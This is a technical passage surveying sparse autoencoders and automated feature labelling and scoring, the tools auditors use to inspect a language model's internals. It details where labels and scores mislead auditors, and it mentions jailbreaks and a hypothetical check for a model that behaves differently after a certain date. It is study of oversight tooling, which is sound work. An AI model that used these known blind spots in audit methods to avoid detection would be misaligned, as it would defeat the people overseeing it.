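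If a feature reappears when an SAE is trained with another seed, that doesn't show that its label is right. Absorption comes from the training objective, which is the same for every seed, so the second SAE may well miss the same cases.

### The training text

An SAE can only learn concepts that occur in its training text, and it tends to neglect rare ones. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used the Pile, which is largely web text, and the other used real conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

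To examine how each SAE represented refusal, the researchers computed a "refusal direction", the model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. The chat SAE's top features were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the web-text SAE's top features responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

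The usual quality measures barely reflected this. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75 percent of the variance and the chat SAE 81 percent. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the SAE to learn a feature for them. The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat data using the base version of Qwen, before its chat training, captured the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE trained on the chat model. The researchers studied only one small model, with one SAE per dataset.

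In experiments with artificial data, SAEs also reconstructed activations well while missing most of the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. One design, TopK, recovered 43 percent of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent. The directions occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, added correlations and hierarchies and again found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good features.

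### Comparison with random dictionaries

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether trained SAEs beat partly random ones. In one baseline for Gemma 2 2B, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

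The SAE with fixed random directions explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained one. But at one sparsity level, both reached an accuracy of 0.70 on a test of how well a single feature can detect a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The SAE whose directions could move a little came close to the trained SAE on all the measures, and equalled or beat it at editing facts in the model, such as which country Paris is in.

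That second baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a direction learned from the data ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

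Other tests do separate trained features from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match equivalent terms, for example between medical vocabularies. Replacing the learned features with random ones made the results clearly worse, even worse than using the raw activations. The random features were active in a less even pattern, which may explain part of the gap. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 SAEs on steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction to change its output. All 15 beat a random direction, but 13 did worse than the direction found by subtracting one group's average activation from another's. Changing only the seed moved the score by up to 18 percentage points.

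### Known and unknown concepts

Simple methods have also beaten SAEs on a safety task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a detector built from a few SAE features to work better on new data because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

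A linear probe on the raw activations generalized better than the SAE features did. Given a harmful and a harmless request from the new data, the probe scored the harmful one higher 99.9 percent of the time. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new data. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half of the gap. Part of the gap came from information the SAE lost, since probes did somewhat worse on its reconstructions than on the original activations. It is also possible that harmful intent does not reduce to a few simple concepts in the model.

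The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing similar results elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE-based detectors with standard ones on 113 tasks and found that the SAE-based detectors had no consistent advantage, even with scarce or mislabelled data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

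Smith and colleagues did have one success, when an SAE feature for question marks revealed a flaw in their data. The feature separated their harmless examples from their harmful ones because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training their detectors, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found such flaws with simpler methods too.

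Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance. SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, Movva and others used SAE features to find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly. A similar study applied SAE features to the human preference data used to train chatbots and found that people often preferred toxic responses.

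Peng and colleagues add that this kind of discovery doesn't require a reliable feature. Once a feature has led researchers to a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature can therefore be useful even if it misses some examples, through absorption or otherwise.

This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't help auditors who want to conclude that something is absent, because an inactive feature gives them no hypothesis to check. Hypotheses about the target itself are also harder to check, because researchers can't label it by reading it, as they can a headline. When Anthropic researchers found a feature for "rabbit" active before a model began the line of verse ending in that word, they had to intervene on the model's activations to confirm that it was planning the rhyme.

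## How a language model labels neurons and features

Auditors cannot examine millions of SAE features one at a time, so they search through short labels such as "currency and exchange rates". Another language model, the explainer, usually writes these labels from snippets of text. In the standard method, the explainer gets almost no information from inside the target model except how strongly the feature was active on those snippets.

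### From snippets to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). For each neuron, GPT-4 received text passages with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. OpenAI released the labels and described them as imperfect. Leo Gao, a member of the team, had noticed that they were too broad.

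Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar pipeline for sparse autoencoders:

1. They run the target on 10 million tokens of text, in pieces of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens that each contain an active token.
3. They put markers around the active tokens and list the activation strengths after each snippet.
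4. They ask the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for a concise description of the pattern.

Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

The snippets limit what a label can describe. A 32-token snippet does not show where in the document it appeared, so if a feature is active only near the start of documents, the explainer will look for something else that the marked words have in common. Paulo and colleagues also expect poor labels for features that depend on longer stretches of text.

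The explainer may also base a label on words that the target had not yet reached when it computed the activation. The target computes each activation from the words up to that point, but the explainer reads the whole snippet. *ADAG* (2026) includes a warning about this in its explainer prompt.

The explainer's instructions also shape the label. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer that it need not mention uninformative snippets, must not list several possible interpretations, and must give the label as its last line. These instructions favour a single tidy concept and include no option to report that there is no pattern. One version of the prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) limits the explainer to ten words.

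### A citation feature labelled "dates"

Suppose a feature is active only on the year in book citations, such as the 1987 in "Oxford University Press, 1987". Large SAEs, which split broad concepts into narrower ones, could easily contain such a feature. The explainer receives ten snippets, each with a marked year, and returns the label "dates", which is true of every snippet.

An auditor who relies on the label "dates" would expect the feature to be active on "12 March", on "next Tuesday" and on the year in "the factory closed in 1987", but it is inactive on all three. An auditor who suspects that the target behaves differently after a certain year might give it prompts that state the current year, see that the feature stays inactive, and wrongly conclude that the target has not registered the year. When the target later writes a reading list, the feature is active on every line, and the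 auditor may conclude that the target is keeping track of time.

The explainer can't directly catch the mistake, because its input doesn't include dates that left the feature inactive. The snippets could still provide indirect evidence. If one date in 20 belongs to a book citation, and a feature responded equally to all dates, the chance that ten random snippets would all be citations is $(1/20)^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But explainers often get the snippets with the strongest responses, not random ones. A feature that responded to every date, and slightly more strongly to dates in citations, could have exactly the same top ten. Snippets from the whole range of response strengths would distinguish that feature from one that responds only to dates in citations.

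### Strong and weak activations

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* still gives its explainers only the ten snippets with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this approach with sampling snippets from the whole range of activations. For one feature, the top snippets led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Snippets from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff" and the television series *Buffy*.

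The researchers tested each label by asking a language model to use it to tell active snippets, whether weakly or strongly active, from inactive ones. The model was right 93 percent of the time with the broader label and 74 percent with the narrower one.

Including weak activations can also make the explainer's label worse. The snippets that activated another feature most strongly were about food, often leftovers, and a label based on them scored 89 percent. Given snippets from the whole range of activation strengths, the explainer wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

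On average, labels were better when the snippets were sampled from the whole range of activation strengths. Labels based on the strongest activations were better at ruling out text where the feature was inactive, but they missed many weak activations. An auditor should therefore trust such a label less when the feature is only weakly active in a transcript.

### One neuron, several meanings

The choice of text also matters. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took one activation vector per sentence from the final layer and looked for the sentences with the highest values for a given neuron.

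Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret, but its apparent meaning changed with the dataset. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels showed characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. But they also both found one in 82 percent of the sets for random directions in the activation space. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

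Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the sentence furthest along any direction tends to have neighbours that also rank near the top. These sentences share a subject even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Another collection of text occupies a different part of the space, so a different cluster ranks highest. The annotators also varied in how many patterns they saw, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per direction.

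SAE features may be less prone to this illusion, since each is active on only a small fraction of tokens. Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored about equally well with either of the two text collections they used. But this doesn't show that the two labels for a given feature agreed, because in BERT, too, each collection gave its own clear pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. In an audit, one of these should resemble the transcripts under investigation, which may be very different from the text used to generate the labels.

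### Words, topics and groups without a name

Explainers also tend to name a topic when the feature tracks a particular word. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked labels from Neuronpedia by running new sentences through the target model. The label for a feature in the open model Qwen3-4B described English negative contractions ending in "n't", but the feature responded to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't". The label for a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B described land-based habitats, animals and planets, but the feature responded mainly to the word "terrestrial" and the fragment "restrial". An auditor relying on that label would expect the feature to be active on a passage about foxes in a forest, but it would probably be inactive unless the passage contained "terrestrial".

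In both cases, the explainer replaced a word with a category that contains it. A concise label has to use named concepts, and some features match none. Han and colleagues describe a feature in Qwen3-4B that responds to "amnesty", "hamstring", "Armstrong" and "Darmstadt", but not to "hamster" or "Amsterdam". An explainer limited to one short pattern would have to leave out some of the words or invent a theme that connects them.

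### What a feature does to the output

All these labels describe what activates a feature, but an auditor usually also wants to know how the feature affects the target's behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL by intervening on the neurons. Even the neurons whose labels had the highest confidence scores had little or no causal effect on the concepts named.

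Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, based labels on a feature's effects instead. Their simplest method needs no text at all:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here $v_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the target's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the target's last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result $w$ shows which tokens the feature most directly promotes or suppresses. The explainer reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label. A second method amplifies the feature while the target processes random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

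To test the labels, the researchers amplified a feature while the target model wrote text. Using the label, a language model then had to pick out this text from three sets, the other two produced by amplifying different features. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the language model was right 49 percent of the time with labels based on activating text, 56 percent with the first output-based method and 55 percent with the second.

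The ranking reversed when the researchers tested whether a label could predict what activates a unit. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86 percent of labels based on activating text passed, while the two sets of output-based labels passed at rates of 71 and 74 percent. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. The output test is noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, so some accurate labels may have failed it.

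The two kinds of label often differ because the features really do respond to one thing and promote another:

| Source | Text that activates the feature | Tokens that it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Competition in business and finance | Words about war, as in "trade war" |
| Liu and colleagues | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Liu and colleagues | "Alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" |
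| Liu and colleagues | "Progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 215 features in Gemma 2 2B that had well-supported descriptions of both what they respond to and what they promote. The two descriptions matched for 29 percent of the features. For 64 percent they named different but related concepts, and for 7 percent the researchers could not establish a connection. The standard for a match was strict, so a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" counted as a mismatch. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a looser standard and a different sample, and judged 41 of 100 pairs similar.

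Even so, the differences can matter in an audit. Neuronpedia labels the "alone" feature "Isolation and individualism", so an auditor looking for the source of a target's hostile language would have little reason to examine that feature.

Output-based labels can also help when no activating text is available. A feature that looks dead may be inactive only because the dataset lacks the right text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features in Gemma 2 2B that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data and wrote prompts using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the running total passed between layers, but only 9 percent of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single token.

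### Explainers that run experiments

MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024 for image models, is an agent built on a model that handles both text and images. Unlike an explainer that only reads snippets, it can test its explanations. It can retrieve the images that activate a neuron most, generate new ones from a description, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. If all the top images show dogs on grass, the agent can replace the grass with snow and check whether the neuron still responds.

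*AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent, which must state its conclusion after 25 rounds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA's tools and lets the agent write its experiments as free-form code. *LINE* (2026) describes a simpler loop, in which a language model receives scores for how strongly a neuron responds to various concepts and proposes new concepts to try. An image generator draws each concept, so the scores depend partly on how well the generator draws it.

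SAGE applies the same idea to SAE features in language models. The agent forms four hypotheses from the ten strongest snippets, writes sentences to test them, and accepts, rejects or refines each one based on the measured activations. For the citation feature, one test sentence, such as "The war ended in 1945", would rule out the label "dates".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's by having a language model write sentences to fit each label. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, 67 percent of the sentences based on SAGE's labels strongly activated the labeled feature, compared with 12 percent for Neuronpedia's. In the same layer of Qwen3-4B, the figures were 28 and 9 percent. They tested only ten features per layer.

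An agent can test only the hypotheses it generates. If its starting snippets are all about buffers, it may never try "Buffy". Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by letting their agent insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which tokens activate the feature. This found triggers missing from the available snippets. For a feature that depends on context, such as the one for citations, the agent also has to find a suitable template.

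Labeling features by experiment takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues' agent uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, whereas the snippets that Paulo and colleagues give their explainer come to 1,280 tokens. Auditors are therefore likely to use agents only on features they have already selected, and they may well have selected them by their snippet-based labels.

### Discovery or recall

An agent may also give the right answer because it has already read that answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published analyses of language models. The agent had to work out the roles of individual components, mostly attention heads, which move information between tokens. Its explanations often matched the published ones. But it did no better overall than the same model reading a fixed set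 of results in a single pass, even though it made an average of 14 tool calls per component.

The best-known of these analyses concerns how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this analysis without running any experiments, it listed attention heads and the roles the original paper gave them. During the tests, it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations were worded differently from the paper. For another task, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but it often guessed their general outline.

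To test whether the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly shuffled versions. Accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70 percent, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Smaller shares made little difference, perhaps because the agent was drawing on memory or because it found the real pattern despite the noise.

Agreement with a published analysis is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis may be wrong. One paper described an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

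Auditors usually study features that nobody has written about, so the agent has no published answer to recall, but it can still fall back on a familiar kind of answer. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested this tendency outside interpretability, on tasks where the true law includes structure missing from the published formula. The models recovered the published part in 92 percent of cases for the formulas they remembered best and 61 percent for those they remembered least. They found the complete law in only 12 to 13 percent of cases, however well they remembered the formula. The newest models did much better. GPT-6 found the complete law in 42 percent of cases, and in 39 percent for the least-remembered formulas.

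## How labels are scored

A label works as a prediction of where a feature is active. A feature labeled "dates" should be active on dates and inactive on other text. Researchers test a label by giving it to a language model, called the scorer, along with some new text but not the activations. The more accurately the scorer predicts where the feature is active, the higher the label's score.

### Simulation

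OpenAI scored its GPT-2 XL labels by simulation, in which the scorer predicts how active the neuron is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

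More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, according to course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*. The low scores were partly due to the neurons. When the OpenAI team searched that layer for directions that GPT-4 could label well, the average rose to 0.718.

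OpenAI's scores came from ten text excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. This method, called top-and-random sampling, saves money because most neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample might contain no activations. But it favours the strongly activating text that explainers base their labels on. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores with random excerpts alone.

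### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads several snippets and picks out those that should activate the feature. Fuzzing marks some tokens in each snippet, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The answers are often scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the scorer's accuracy on positive examples with its accuracy on negative ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

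With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and simulation about $3,600. The same label can score very differently on different tests. A label about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a web address but not predict which parts of it activated the feature. A label about verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it described the active tokens well enough but was too vague about the sentences they appeared in.

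### Why a broad label can score well

Let $A$ be the set of texts that activate a feature and $L$ the set of texts that fit its label. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}$$

A label with low recall misses cases where the feature is active, and one with low precision covers cases where the feature is inactive. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

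Take the book-citation feature with the label "dates" again. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 snippets contain a date and 50 of those dates are in book citations:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet contains a date | 50 | 950 |
| Snippet contains no date | 0 | 99,000 |

The label has perfect recall but only 5 percent precision. Suppose a detection test uses the 50 active snippets and 50 random inactive ones. A scorer that applies the label correctly accepts all 50 active snippets. Fewer than 1 in 100 inactive snippets contain a date, so the test has a 62 percent chance of including none, in which case the label gets a perfect score. On average, the label's balanced accuracy is 99.5 percent. If all 50 inactive snippets were near misses, such as "12 March" or "the factory closed in 1987", its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing.

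One way to find near misses is to use text that activates similar features. EleutherAI, a research group, tried this with features whose decoder directions were close to the tested feature's. Delisle and Tan include up to 50 such snippets per feature as a harder version of the detection test.

Another test, which Han and colleagues used on SAGE's labels, checks whether new text written from the label activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, but which Neuronpedia labels as third-person singular verbs. Sentences written from that label failed to activate it. This test has the opposite weakness, because a label that is too narrow can pass. If a feature responds to "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", sentences written from a label that mentions only "don't" will all activate it.

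### Errors in the highest-scoring labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues examined 300 of OpenAI's labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They measured precision by having GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted each label, and recall by searching a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron.

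Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one test sentence and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Randomly assigned labels had an F1 of zero, so OpenAI's labels did contain information. But within this top group, labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores.

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction $q$ of texts mention 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is

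$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, this is about 0.5 percent.

### Which measures penalise bad labels

A good measure should give a lower score to a label that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures on units of vision and language models. In one test, they randomly removed half of the marks showing which inputs fit the correct label, as if the label were too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of marks by adding wrong ones at random, as if the label were too broad.

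A measure passed if the score fell noticeably, by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units in both tests. Only five measures passed. The table shows how often the score fell for six of the 18:

| Measure | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
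| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy barely falls when a label is too broad, because most units are rarely active. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of texts, and its label covers twice as many texts as it should, a scorer wrongly accepts a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of the inactive texts, and balanced accuracy falls by half that fraction. For $p = 0.001$, it falls by only 0.0005, even though the feature is inactive on half of the texts that fit the label. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active on less than 0.1 percent of their data, so auditors usually face this situation.

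Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well the measures separate correct from incorrect labels for units whose meaning is known, such as the outputs of a classifier. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1. With top-and-random sampling, it scored 0.66.

### Scoring without reading the label

The way researchers build a test can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features. Neuronpedia had cut the snippets so that the most active token was usually in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and accepts any snippet whose middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers, which read the label.

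Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. The rule would still score 0.880 if the marks on the negative examples were placed at random. The language models rarely repeated the rule's few mistakes, so they were probably not using it. Even so, a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

Chen recommends reporting the best result such a rule can achieve, and checking that the score collapses when the labels are shuffled among features. On text cut at random points, which removes the clue about position, one commercial scorer achieved a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The real labels therefore helped, but the predictions were still far from accurate.

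Scores for individual labels are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within features}}}$$

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps the same score when the researchers repeat the test. When they drew new activating snippets from the same collection of text, the value was about 0 for simulation. For detection, it was 0.18 in one target model and 0.07 in another. On these two tests, the ten top-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly steady, which hides how much individual scores changed. An auditor who looks only at the features with the best-scoring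 labels may be choosing them largely by luck.

### Testing what a neuron does

A label can predict a neuron's activations well without describing anything that the target uses. OpenAI proposed a test for this, called ablation scoring. Researchers replace the neuron's activations with the ones the scorer predicted from the label, and measure how much the target's output changes:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

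Here $D_{\text{predicted}}$ is the average change in the target's next-token probabilities when researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the change when they set the neuron to its average value. A score of 1 means that the predicted activations work as well as the real ones. The test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used correlation instead.

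Huang and colleagues used a different intervention. Suppose the target correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". The researchers run the second prompt but give some neurons the values they had on the first. If those neurons carry the year, the target should now answer 2001. In general, let $s$ be the first prompt, $b$ the second, $M$ the target and $z$ the neurons' values on $s$. The intervention succeeds if

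$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $a \leftarrow z$ means setting the neurons to those values, and $\tau$ picks out the relevant part of the answer.

The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the target's behaviour in this way, so they also tested groups. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept worked far better than either. This shows that some neurons did influence the answers, but the labels were a poor guide to them.

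Labels are usually scored by how well they describe what activates a feature, but Paulo and colleagues' intervention score tests how well they describe its effects. They amplify a feature while the target model generates text, then measure how much more probability the scorer assigns to the feature's label given that text than given ordinary output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a low fuzzing score may mean that a feature is easier to describe by its effects than by what activates it.

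### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so one might expect its features to be hard to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

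- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token on entry)
- a control, in which the weights were trained but every token entered the model as fresh random noise

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. Earlier work on single-layer models had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

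A likely explanation is that random weights still preserve the identity of each input word. The word "tasks", for example, always enters the network as the same vector, so it produces a consistent pattern that an SAE can detect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with random weights and trained embeddings, "tasks" was the only active token in each of one feature's top snippets, and Llama's label for that feature began "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs". In the control, the same word enters as a different vector each time, so it produces no consistent pattern.

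Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that could separate the trained models from the random ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activations spread across different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to one token has $H = 0$, and one that responds equally to eight has $H = 3$. In trained models, average $H$ rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the random models, features mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

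Labels for a random network can be correct. A feature in such a network can respond to the word "tasks", and a label that describes this deserves a good score. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the target learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

A useless SAE does get a low score. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.55 for a random SAE, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

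Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the target and reporting both results. They also call for measures of how abstract features are. Their first attempt measures how widely a feature's responses are spread across tokens, but a feature could respond to many tokens without representing anything abstract.

### Shared errors of labeller and scorer

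Researchers often use the same model to write labels and to score them. OpenAI used GPT-4 for both tasks. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the same practice in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini for both.

A labeller and scorer cannot produce a high score merely by agreeing with each other, because the true activations come from the target. But they may interpret a vague label in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean Italian food in general or only pizza ingredients. A scorer similar to the labeller may predict the activations well from such a label, while an auditor takes it to mean something else. The score would then overstate the label's usefulness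 to the auditor.

The two models may also have the same weaknesses. Language models process tokens and have no direct access to the letters inside them. Huang and colleagues checked their test sentences by hand and found that more than 95 percent were valid, but most of the mistakes involved properties such as spelling. If a feature responds to a spelling pattern, a labeller may miss the pattern, and a scorer may misapply a correct label.

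Shared errors matter more when researchers treat agreement between models as evidence in itself. *DECODE* (2026), for example, includes a consensus score for three independently generated labels per feature. Suppose two models each answer 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of questions, and 94 percent of the answers they agree on are correct. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question, but only 80 percent of those answers are correct, the same as for one model alone.

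*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions by testing how well different kinds of agreement distinguished a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For Mistral-7B, agreement among its own repeated answers scored 0.70, and agreement with two models from other families scored 0.82. Agreement with other families also scored higher for three of the other four models, but not for Phi-3-mini. Some of the advantage may have come from the models in the other families being larger.

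The evidence on the labels themselves is more reassuring. Paulo and colleagues had Llama write labels, then compared Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as simulation scorers. Claude gave higher scores on average. On a sample of 100 features, Claude's simulation scores also agreed slightly better with Llama's fuzzing scores than Llama's own simulation scores did (0.75 against 0.69). If the labels had depended on patterns specific to Llama, Claude should have done worse. However, Claude may be a better scorer, and the two models may share ways of interpreting labels that a human reader doesn't. In a separate comparison of 81 labels, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

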